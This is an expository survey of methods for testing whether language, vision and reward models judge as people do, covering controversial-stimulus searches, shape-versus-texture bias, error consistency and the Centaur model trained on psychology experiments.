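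In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) found that neither greater size nor instruction training reliably improved scores on three tests of inference. One of them, PLANE, includes the valid inference from "red car" to "red vehicle" and the invalid one from "small elephant" to "small animal." The results seem to contradict the idea that more capable models score higher, but all the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and many may have given answers that didn't depend on the question. A model that gives the same answer to every question in an evenly balanced yes-or-no test scores 33.33 on the measure used for PLANE, and five of the twelve models scored exactly that.

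Dhar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states. These classifiers recovered the right answers to PLANE and a second test more often than chance, even where the models' own answers were poor. This makes it more plausible that the models studied by Sathe and colleagues also held information that their word probabilities did not reflect, but it doesn't prove that a model uses such information when it answers.

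*KoNeoBench (2026)* tested new words instead of new pairs. It compared GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, with 20 native Korean speakers on questions about recently coined Korean words, using 50 words for each task. Linguistics students did better than GPT-5.4 on the two tasks that depend most on how Korean forms words. The model did better than the speakers as a group at identifying which specialised field a word belongs to.

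*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models (2026)* reports that models including GPT-5.4 interpreted invented words in unusual constructions much as people do, but did not apply to those words a restriction they followed with familiar ones. One restriction of this kind is that English speakers say "the child is asleep" but not "the asleep child". When asked directly which class each invented word belonged to, GPT-5.4 was right 79 times out of 80.

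## Sentences built so that two models must disagree

Researchers came up with the homemade cat and the beard cut off "to shave him" by guessing where a model might go wrong. Given two models that both match people on ordinary items, a search program can instead look for items on which the models give opposite answers. People can't agree with both, so at least one model must differ from them on each of these items, and human ratings show which. The researcher needs ratings only for these items.

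Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, tried this first with images. They took nine programs that recognise handwritten digits, a task on which many different designs score almost perfectly. To make what they call a controversial stimulus, they adjusted random noise until one program confidently detected a 7 and another a 3. Thirty people then rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. The program that best predicted their ratings overall models what each digit looks like. On the ordinary digits alone, it did worse than programs that only learn to tell digits apart, so a researcher who tested only those images would have preferred one of those programs. People saw no digit at all in many of the controversial images, which counted against both programs that had confidently detected one.

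### Nine language models and one question

Two of the same researchers later extended the method to language. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models by the probability each assigns to a sentence. The simplest two, 2-gram and 3-gram, are tables of how often each sequence of two or three words occurs in a large collection of text. Two others, RNN and LSTM, are recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. The remaining five (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, ELECTRA and GPT-2) are transformers, the design used in today's chatbots.

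A hundred native English speakers in the United States saw two eight-word sentences at a time. They chose the one they would be more likely to encounter in speech or writing, and said how confident they were. Ten people judged each pair. A model's choice was the sentence it assigned the higher probability, and its accuracy was the share of human choices it matched.

The first set consisted of 90 pairs of sentences drawn at random from Reddit. Two models chose the same sentence from a pair 84.5% of the time on average, and GPT-2 and RoBERTa did so 93.3% of the time. All nine models predicted people's choices better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly, even between GPT-2 and a table of two-word counts. None was significantly below the noise ceiling, the accuracy of predicting each person's choice from the majority choice of the other nine people.

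Ninety pairs is a small sample, but more ordinary data doesn't always solve the problem. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) simulated much larger experiments with 20 vision models. They first adjusted each model to fit 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. Then they had one model generate artificial answers, with as much noise as human ones, and checked whether a standard analysis would identify that model as the best predictor of its own answers. Even with millions of answers, the analysis did so less than 80% of the time, partly because the fitting had made the models more alike. The pictures had also been selected at random rather than chosen to separate the models.

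### Selecting and building the pairs

For the second set, Golan and colleagues had every model rank 231,725 real eight-word sentences from Reddit by probability. They discarded the sentences that all the models placed on the same side of the median. The remaining 85,749 could form about 3.7 billion pairs. An optimisation program selected ten sentence pairs for each of the 36 pairings of models. In every pair, one model ranked the first sentence in its upper half and the second as low as possible, and the other model did the reverse.

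Real sentences cover only a small part of what eight words can express, so the researchers built the third set by editing. The search goes as follows:

1. Take a real sentence, and decide which of two models should "accept" the edited version and which should "reject" it.
2. Pick one of the eight word positions and consider replacements from a vocabulary of 29,157 words.
3. Rule out any replacement that makes the sentence less probable than the original according to the accepting model.
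4. Among the rest, keep the one that lowers the probability most according to the rejecting model.
5. Go on to another position, and stop after eight attempts in a row have brought no improvement.

The program edited an original sentence n into a new sentence s, minimising log p(s | rejecting model) while keeping log p(s | accepting model) ≥ log p(n | accepting model). For the slower models, it tried only the most promising replacements.

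The program then returns to the original sentence and swaps the models' roles. For example, it started with "Luke has a ton of experience with winning". When it lowered GPT-2's rating without lowering ELECTRA's, the result was "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". With the roles reversed, it was "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". GPT-2 rates the first edited sentence lower than the original and the second no lower, while ELECTRA does the reverse, so the two models must rank the edited sentences in opposite orders. People judge the sentences only after the search is over.

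The program produced 100 of these triplets (an original and its two edits) for each pair of models. The researchers kept ten of the triplets on which the models disagreed most, spread across more and less probable originals. Participants compared the two edits with each other and each edit with the original, but no participant saw the same sentence twice.

GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which had agreed on 93.3% of the random pairs, disagree on this pair of edited sentences. The scores are log probabilities, so a number closer to zero means a more probable sentence.

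| Sentence | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can reach his stories on an instant" | −64.92 | −59.98 | 10 |
| "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" | −40.45 | −90.87 | 0 |

If these are natural logarithms, GPT-2 rated the second sentence about 40 billion times as probable as the first. All ten people chose the same sentence as RoBERTa.

### How far the models separated

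The paper gives rankings and significance tests for each set in its text but shows the exact accuracies only in charts. For the selected and edited pairs, the researchers scored each model only on pairs the search had targeted at that model. The last column shows how often at least nine of the ten raters made the same choice, which would happen about 2% of the time if they chose at random.

| Pairs | Models' accuracy | Significantly below the noise ceiling | Near-unanimous raters |
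|---|---|---|---|
| Random real sentences | All above 50%, no significant differences | None | 52.2% |
| Selected real sentences | GPT-2 and RoBERTa highest, 2-gram lowest | All except GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA | 36.6% |
| Two edited sentences | GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ahead of the other six; RNN, 3-gram and 2-gram far below 50% | All except GPT-2 | 60.0% |
| Original and an edit that the model accepts | All below 50% | All | 67.6% |

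So the models that looked interchangeable on random sentences were very different. Across all the pairs, GPT-2 matched people best, followed by RoBERTa and ELECTRA, but every model fell short of the ceiling.

Accuracy on the selected and edited pairs, however, only measures how well a model matches people relative to the other models tested. When two models make opposite choices, each human choice matches exactly one of them, so their accuracies add up to 100%. The average over all nine models therefore has to be 50%, however good the models are. If a model's accuracy is 30%, people sided with the other model on 70% of these choices, but the model could still agree with people more often on other pairs. GPT-2's good result on pairs of edited sentences likewise depends partly on its being compared with weaker models.

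Comparing an edit with its original is a harder test for GPT-2. In the pairs where GPT-2 accepted the edit and 2-gram, a table of two-word counts, rejected it, people chose the edited sentence only 22 times out of 100 and so agreed with 2-gram the other 78 times. The search had used 2-gram, the worst of the models, to find a weakness in GPT-2, a much better one.

Some of these errors involve nearly tied scores. RoBERTa gave "This is why I will never understand boys" a score of −46.88 and the same sentence with "kiss" in place of "understand" a score of −46.75. This counts as a full error because all ten people chose the original, and a model that matched people would not have scored the two sentences so closely.

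The same technique exposed a fault in a common way of computing sentence probabilities. BERT and similar models learn to fill in missing words, so they don't directly give a probability for a whole sentence. A popular shortcut, the pseudo-log-likelihood, hides each token in turn, scores it given all the others and adds up the scores. On the random pairs, this shortcut predicted people's choices slightly better than the method Golan and colleagues had developed. They then used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA to build 120 pairs on which the two methods disagreed, and showed them to 30 new participants. The shortcut did far worse for all three models. With RoBERTa, it favoured "Stravinsky cupboard nanny contented burglar babysitting unsupervised bathtub" over a roughly grammatical sentence that all 30 people preferred. The shortcut fails because it overrates long words, which consist of several tokens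 that are each easy to guess from the others.

### Are the sentences too strange to matter?

Golan and colleagues defend testing models on sentences nobody is likely to write, such as one about beheading "a rattles an an antelope", even though a user may not care how a model rates them. They argue that ordinary text can't show whether a model relies on the features people care about or on others that usually accompany them, which was the problem with harm and the word "steals". Their best evidence is the 2-gram table, which did well on random sentences although it uses only neighbouring words.

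That is a good answer for a scientist who wants to know whether a model processes language as people do. For someone who only wants a substitute for human raters, the answer's value depends on whether inputs like these will turn up. The selected sentences are more relevant to that user because people wrote all of them on Reddit. Six of the nine models still fell below the ceiling on those sentences.

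Even on these sentences, a mismatch with human raters doesn't necessarily show a flaw in the model. GPT-2 rated "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" above "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", but all ten people chose the sentence about rust. Vernon Roche is a character in a video game series, and the participants had probably never heard of him. GPT-2 may have learned from gaming discussions how often people mention him, so its rating could be accurate for text on Reddit even though it didn't match the participants' choices.

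The dispute over reworded moral scenarios was about whether the items were unclear or only unfamiliar, and agreement among raters helps to answer that question here. People were near-unanimous more often when comparing two edited sentences (60.0%) than two random real ones (52.2%), so strangeness evidently didn't prevent a shared view. Golan and colleagues concede that comparing two bad sentences may involve a different kind of judgement, in which people weigh one fault against another. Comparing an original with its edit largely avoids this problem, and all nine models failed that test.

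A newer experiment with images keeps the search closer to realistic inputs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched over the settings of a program that generates photograph-like pictures, instead of over individual pixels. They tested four image classifiers trained to resist tiny malicious changes to a picture. The search produced 1,008 images that two classifiers put in different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each image. The images don't all look natural, but people classified them consistently. A person's choice matched the majority of the other raters 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, and matched the four classifiers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

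All four classifiers scored close to 50%, which Reznik and colleagues describe as roughly at chance. Their average had to be about 50%, for the reason given above, but the individual scores could have varied. If one classifier had shared people's categories, it would have matched their judgments in most of its disagreements with the others and scored around 85%. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other classifiers that played no part in the search, so nothing fixed their average in advance. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants judging the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. The gap is surely smaller on everyday photographs, because these images are difficult by design, but disagreement among the raters doesn't explain it.

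### Reward models and newer language models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and nobody seems to have repeated the sentence experiment with current models. One obstacle is that the search needs a model's probability for any sentence, which some commercial models don't provide. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, avoided this problem by comparing finished answers. For each of four skills, they selected from 30,000 prompts the ten on which two models' answers differed most in meaning, while avoiding prompts that resembled one another. Thirteen postgraduates then chose the better answer. In mathematical reasoning, ten prompts per pair of models ranked seven models in the same order as a standard test of about 8,000 questions, except that the bottom two were swapped. Ten random prompts per pair did worse,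 placing the second-best model fifth. This is good evidence that choosing prompts on which models disagree gets more information from each human rating, although the study measured the quality of answers, not whether a model judges as people do.

Reward models are a closer parallel because they score outputs in place of human judges. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten of them in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They collected five answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For each pair of reward models, they then selected the ten pairs of answers on which the two models' preferences differed most. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, picked the better answer in each of the 450 pairs. Three human researchers also judged 200 pairs, and Claude's choice matched their majority on 94.5% of them.

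The reward models agreed with Claude in 24.9% to 91.6% of their disagreements with one another. These rates average 49.9%, so the lowest figure again means that a model differed from Claude in three quarters of its disagreements, not that it misjudges three quarters of all answers. The models' ranking is more informative. It differed substantially from their ranking on RewardBench 2, a fixed benchmark, where the last-place model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, did much better. Its benchmark score evidently failed to reveal some weakness relative to the other models.

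It is less clear how serious the weakness is, because some of the disputes look like matters of taste. In one, both answers correctly explain that lemmings don't commit mass suicide, and Claude preferred the more comprehensive one. Which pairs the search picks also depends on how the researchers put the scores on a common scale. They used each reward model's lowest and highest scores as the endpoints, so a single extreme score would shrink the gaps between all of that model's other scores.

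*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a search that generates new responses instead of choosing them from a pool. It trains a language model to produce responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low, then adds them to the training data for reward models. The low second score matters because a search for disagreement alone could return responses that both reward models score highly, but to different degrees.

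*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used disagreement between large language models to look for problems in over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values. Where twelve leading models disagreed most, answers that broke a developer's written rules were 5 to 13 times as common. The paper judged answers against those rules rather than human ratings, but the result still supports the idea behind the method, that disagreement between models is a good guide to where at least one of them has gone wrong.

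### Errors that both models share

A search for disagreement can't find an item on which both models are wrong in the same way. If both models respond to the word "steals", they will rate the sentence about the woman who steals a glance at the clock as morally wrong, and the search will miss it. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte make the same point about images that fool two classifiers alike.

The size of this blind spot depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each disagrees with people on 10% of items. If their errors are independent, they share errors on 1% of items and disagree with each other on 18%, so a search for disagreements can find nine tenths of each model's errors. If they share errors on 9% of items, they disagree with each other on only 2%, and the search can find one tenth.

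Recent evidence suggests that the overlap in models' errors is large and may be growing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. A search for inputs on which two models disagree may therefore miss more of their errors when the models are among the best than when they are mediocre.

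Different kinds of system can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with two decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automatic judge. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The LLM judges also repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model, Jev, made with confidence. The paper suggests several possible causes, including similar training, unstated conventions among the raters and disagreement between raters, but its data can't show which of these were responsible.

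Pairing models that work differently should help, even if one is much weaker. The 2-gram table was the worst of the nine language models, but it still exposed errors in GPT-2, probably because the two work so differently.

Another remedy is to compare the best model directly with people. Auto-Psych, the system in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), runs psychology experiments automatically. It picks the stimuli that should best distinguish several models of how people think, collects participants' answers, and then proposes eight statistics on which the leading model's predictions might differ from those answers. It uses any differences to improve the models. This can catch an error that all the models share, but only if the error shows up on stimuli chosen because the models disagreed about them.

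Researchers therefore still need items chosen without regard to the models' answers. A search for disagreement would probably have missed "homemade cat", because nearly all the models accepted a homemade cat as a cat. Ross and colleagues found the models' error only because they had asked people about the phrase.

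## Images with the shape of one object and the texture of another

A photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. A classifier that responds only to outlines and one that responds only to fur will both label it correctly, so researchers can't tell from accuracy on photographs which cue a classifier uses. The same problem arose with harm and the word "steals", but with images, researchers can create the missing combinations themselves. Golan and his colleagues used a search program to find images that classifiers label differently, whereas a team led by Robert Geirhos decided beforehand which cues would conflict.

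Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image classifiers. All four were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The team first removed texture by reducing objects to silhouettes or line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. But a network trained on photographs may fail on a drawing simply because its training included no drawings, so the team also wanted images that kept both shape and texture.

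They started with 160 pictures of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category. Animal textures were usually skin or fur, and bottle textures showed many bottles side by side. They used only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. They then combined the pictures by style transfer. In this technique, a neural network records the layout of one picture and the statistics of the small patterns in another, and a program adjusts an image until it has both. A cat combined with elephant skin keeps its ears and tail, but the skin covers both the cat and the background.

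This produced 1,280 cue-conflict images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of them the categories matched, which left 1,200 with a conflict. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer.

### Shape answers and texture answers

Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the number of answers that match either cue:

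shape bias = shape answers/(shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a network gives the shape's category for 150 of the 1,200 images, the texture's category for 550 and some other category for 500. Shape bias excludes the 500 other answers, so the network's shape bias is 150/(150 + 550), or 21%.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
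| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People and networks had both recognised almost all the original objects and textures, so this large difference appeared only when the two were combined. The instructions don't seem to explain the difference. Ten other people told to ignore texture gave almost the same answers as the first group, and ten more told to ignore shape still showed a substantial shape bias.

The networks may have learned to use texture because texture alone is nearly enough to classify photographs. A version of ResNet-50 that could only respond to patches nine pixels wide had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full network. To make texture useless, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained ResNet-50 on the results. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, so the network's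 design had not forced it to prefer texture. The new network was also more accurate on most kinds of distorted images, but less accurate on blurred images and ordinary photographs.

### Whether they fail on the same images

Two observers with equal accuracy may still find different images difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this called error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each answer is correct, instead of to the answers themselves. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong should be

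c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

As in the usual formula, κ is (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp), where c_obs is the share actually observed.

If two observers each label 90 of 100 images correctly, they should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the images by chance (0.81 + 0.01).

| Errors they share | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| None | 80% | −0.11 |

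Accuracy is the same in all three rows. The measure does not distinguish between wrong answers, so two observers count as agreeing even if one mistakes a bear for a dog and the other mistakes it for a truck.

On the cue-conflict images, with the shape's category counted as correct, the average κ was .331 between two people but only .068 between a person and ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and CNNs very probably use different strategies. But ResNet-50 was correct on 18% of the images and people on about 78%, so one was right and the other wrong on at least 60% of them. With accuracies that far apart, κ can't exceed about .12 on average, even if people and the network find the same images hard. The low κ adds little to the shape-bias result because it mostly reflects how rarely the network chose the shape.

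Ordinary photographs avoid this limit, because people and networks were both right about 96% of the time. On these photographs, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet made errors slightly less like people's. The result is tentative because only two people took the test, but it does not support the idea that a better benchmark score brings a network closer to human judgement.

The networks were much more consistent with one another. The κ between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, was .711.

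### Larger models and models that take instructions

Networks have since come much closer to people on this test. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a transformer that classifies images, compared with 96% for people. That was the highest recorded for a vision model at the time. Its developers pretrained it on about four billion images. A collection that large may well contain restyled pictures, so images that combine one object's shape with another's texture were probably more familiar to ViT-22B than to the networks of 2018.

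Vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model, so their answers depend on the question as well as the image. A shape-bias score for one of these models therefore describes the model together with a particular prompt. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues asked a range of vision-language models which of the 16 categories best described each cue-conflict image. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% across the models. Rewording the prompt, for instance to ask for the primary shape, moved shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% with little effect on accuracy. Prompts that asked for texture often shifted the score more than prompts that asked for shape.

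Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) extended the method to other cues and much newer models in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*. They built images with seven kinds of conflict between cues and collected ten human answers for each image. One kind combines the coarse, blurry content of one picture with the fine detail of another. Another kind places a word naming one object across a picture of a different object. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the first cue.

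| Conflict | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse content or fine detail | 79.5 | 44.1 | 60.4 | 55.8 |
| Pictured object or written word | 67.5 | 93.4 | 56.7 | 88.0 |
| Left picture or right picture | 51.2 | 72.2 | 47.2 | 53.3 |
| Foreground or background | 59.5 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 52.9 |

These models nearly always named one of the objects, so the differences don't come from a failure to recognise anything. The differences also vary between models. Gemma followed the written word less often than people did, and InternVL followed it more often. People's preference for coarse content also varies with how large the image appears to them.

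Prompts removed some differences but not others. When asked for the written word, Gemma-4-12B gave it 98.7% of the time, up from 6.6%. When asked for the coarse content, it gave that answer 56.5% of the time, up only from 44.1%. Gavrikov and colleagues found that several of the cues that prompts failed to bring out were only weakly recoverable from the visual information that reaches the language model, which limits how much better wording can help.

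### Which cue wins and which cue a network needs

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the original experiment measured the wrong thing. A network may classify a conflicting image by its texture because the texture is conspicuous, even if it could classify ordinary photographs well without texture. They also object to how Geirhos's team made and presented the images. The texture pictures contain colour and pieces of outline as well as texture, and style transfer spreads the texture over the background, which gives it an advantage over the shape. The buttons people clicked showed silhouettes of the categories, which may have encouraged shape answers.

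Good evidence supports the objection about the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking out the background texture raised ordinary networks' scores as much as training on restyled pictures had raised scores on the standard images. Geirhos's team had also tested silhouettes filled with texture on a white background. The networks' texture bias was weaker there too, although people still favoured shape.

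Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy fell. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the picture into 9 squares and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, they shuffled 36 smaller squares. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of any photograph and chose from a list of names instead of silhouettes. The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that people and networks kept.

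| Observer | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when the squares were shuffled. Even the smaller squares still contain a lot of texture, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have stayed fairly accurate. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mostly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this dependence. CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, came closest to people.

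The experiment is strong evidence that these networks need local shape, but weaker evidence that they don't need texture. By the team's measures, shuffling 36 squares left about 18% of the shape information, while a smoothing filter almost identical to the one in the experiment left about 52% of the texture. Some of the difference between the shape and texture columns may therefore come from the strength of the alterations. Comparisons within a column are safer because people and networks saw the same pictures. With smoothing, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so this network did depend on fine surface detail more than people did, and the paper's title is stronger than that result supports.

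Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, accept much of the criticism of cue-conflict images but consider the replacement incomplete, partly because it doesn't fully account for low-level texture. They also object to the shape-bias formula. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A rising score may therefore mean only that a network has become worse at recognising texture.

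They also measured how well people agree about the images. Eighty-eight participants identified the object that supplied either the shape or the texture. On the original cue-conflict images, the kappa among raters was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. The human shape bias of 96% may therefore be partly due to textures that people couldn't identify. This would also help explain why participants found it so hard to ignore shape when Geirhos's team told them to.

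Kim and colleagues built a set of 6,000 images that present shape and texture separately, and raters agreed much more on these (0.98 and 0.80). For each cue, a network's score depends on how high it ranks the right label among all its possible answers. On this test, texture accounted for 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images. But the new set measures how well a network can use each cue alone, in categories chosen because one cue is distinctive. It can't replace a conflict test for finding out what a network will do when the cues disagree, which is the case that matters for unfamiliar combinations.

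### Shape bias and other unusual images

Models with a higher shape bias have agreed more closely with people on some unusual images, but not reliably. The most favourable evidence comes from cue-conflict images. In the 2020 study, the version of ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 81% had an error consistency with people of .195, compared with .068 for the standard version. This is still well below the .331 between people. Shape bias and error consistency were also likely to rise together, because both count shape answers on the same images.

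Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, showing 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, rotated pictures and pictures with added noise, to 90 people and 52 models. Some of the models had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it. The more of this training a network had, the higher its shape bias, and the highest scores exceeded those of nearly all other models. But these networks also became worse at handling random distortions, and rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. Kim and colleagues later found that adversarial training had no significant effect on shape preference in their own images, so the cue-conflict score may have been misleading about these networks.

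Models that were accurate on unusual images did not necessarily make human-like errors either. On 12 of the 17 sets, the best models were more accurate than people, who saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The models' errors on those sets were still unlike people's, and the more accurate models were no closer than the others. On the other five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred pictures and cue-conflict images), more accurate models also made errors more like people's. All five sets remove an object's fine texture or make it misleading, so a network that can recognize objects without it may well fail where people fail. But people were more accurate than the models on these sets, and closing a large accuracy gap raises the highest possible κ, so part of the increase in κ may be due to the smaller gap alone.

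ViT-22B set records for shape bias and for error consistency across the 17 sets, but with different versions of the model, fine-tuned at different image resolutions. Small differences in error consistency deserve little weight, however. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated the 2021 results with confidence intervals and confirmed that people agree more with one another than with the models. The models' intervals overlapped, so the data are not enough to determine which model is most like people.

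*LAION-C* (2025) introduced harder distortions for models trained on images from across the web, and found that the models' error consistency with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. The benchmark has only one human answer per image, so the consistency between two people on the same images cannot be calculated. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore be ordinary disagreement between people.

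## A model trained on ten million choices from psychology experiments

Most of the models discussed so far learned from text or photographs, and researchers compared them with people afterwards. If such comparisons can miss differences between models and people, one remedy is to train a model on human behaviour in as many situations as possible. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, using more than ten million choices that people had made in psychology experiments. Their model, Centaur, is the one whose ratings of the reworded moral scenarios matched people's no better than plain Llama's did. Its developers describe it as able to predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, including experiments absent from its training.

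### Training and scoring

The training data, called Psych-101, cover 160 experiments and 60,092 participants. Many are simple games. In a two-armed bandit, a participant repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and learns from the payouts which is better. In other experiments, people choose between lotteries, remember letters or predict the weather from tarot cards. Binz and colleagues wrote out each participant's whole session as text, starting with the instructions and then reporting every trial, such as pressing C and losing 8 points.

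They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these texts, keeping its existing parameters fixed and training only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the model to predict only the participants' choices, not the instructions or the payouts. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

The measure of success is the average negative log-likelihood, which is the mean of −ln p across all choices, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person actually did. If a participant makes three choices to which the model had given probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the score is (0.22 + 0.69 + 0.11)/3 = 0.34. Lower scores are better, and guessing evenly between two options scores ln 2, or 0.69. If 70% of people press C in some situation, a model that can't tell those people apart does best by giving C a probability of 0.7, so the measure depends on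 the distribution of human choices as well as the most common one.

The model's input for each prediction includes everything the same participant did earlier in the session. Much of the later dispute is about this detail.

### How far the tests were from the training data

For the first test, Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. For the other tests, they used experiments that Psych-101 doesn't contain. They compared Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with cognitive models, mathematical models that psychologists designed for particular kinds of task.

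| Test | Change from training | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out participants | New people, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets | New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | New domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because some tasks have more options or less predictable answers than others. On held-out participants, Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. Its average score of 0.44 is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. But this test uses new items from the same source, so we would already expect success based on ordinary sampling theory.

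The magic-carpet test changes only the story of a task in the training data, Psych-101. In this two-step task, one choice leads to a second, which may bring a reward. The Psych-101 version has spaceships flying to distant planets.

Maggie's farm is a bandit game with three options. Psych-101 has bandit games with two options and with more than three, so the new game falls between familiar cases. The cognitive model's score was not much better than the 1.10 (ln 3) expected from guessing. The researchers had fitted it to a two-option game, so its poor score mainly shows that it transfers poorly, and Llama is the more demanding baseline.

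The logical reasoning test departs furthest from the training data. Its questions came from material based on the American law school admission test, and the team had deliberately kept studies of logical reasoning out of Psych-101, though it does contain problems about probability and causes. Centaur did better than Llama, but there was no suitable cognitive model to compare it with. Part of its gain over Llama may come from patterns that hold across experiments, such as how often people make mistakes, rather than from anything specific to logical reasoning.

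The team also tested the models on six other experiments from outside the training data, including moral decisions and economic games. Centaur was significantly better than Llama on five. On the sixth, a long sequence of linked decisions, the difference was not significant (p = .144).

### Predictions without the task

When the paper appeared, Binz said that Centaur "needs to be externally validated by the research community", according to Ryan Whalen's article in The Debrief. Outside researchers soon asked how much, if at all, Centaur's success depended on the experiments.

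If someone playing a game with two options repeats their previous choice on 90% of trials, a rule that always gives repetition a probability of 0.9 would score 0.33 on this person, far better than guessing. The rule uses no information about the options or their rewards. A model that learned many such patterns could predict the choices of held-out participants well without having learned how people respond to the task.

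One of the original analyses already suggested that Centaur relied heavily on past choices. Binz and colleagues could estimate a noise ceiling in two experiments, and Centaur far exceeded it. They explain that Centaur picks up patterns in the context, which the usual ceiling does not take into account. When they had it predict each response without the earlier ones, it did only about as well as the cognitive models and reached roughly half the ceiling. Its entire advantage over those models in the two experiments therefore came from context. Somebody's earlier bets are real evidence of how cautious they are, so using them isn't necessarily a fault, but a researcher simulating a new participant has no earlier choices to supply.

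Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested the task description and the history of choices separately. They found that Centaur could beat the cognitive models even when the text described no task. When they removed the history of choices, Centaur did worse than those models on other tasks.

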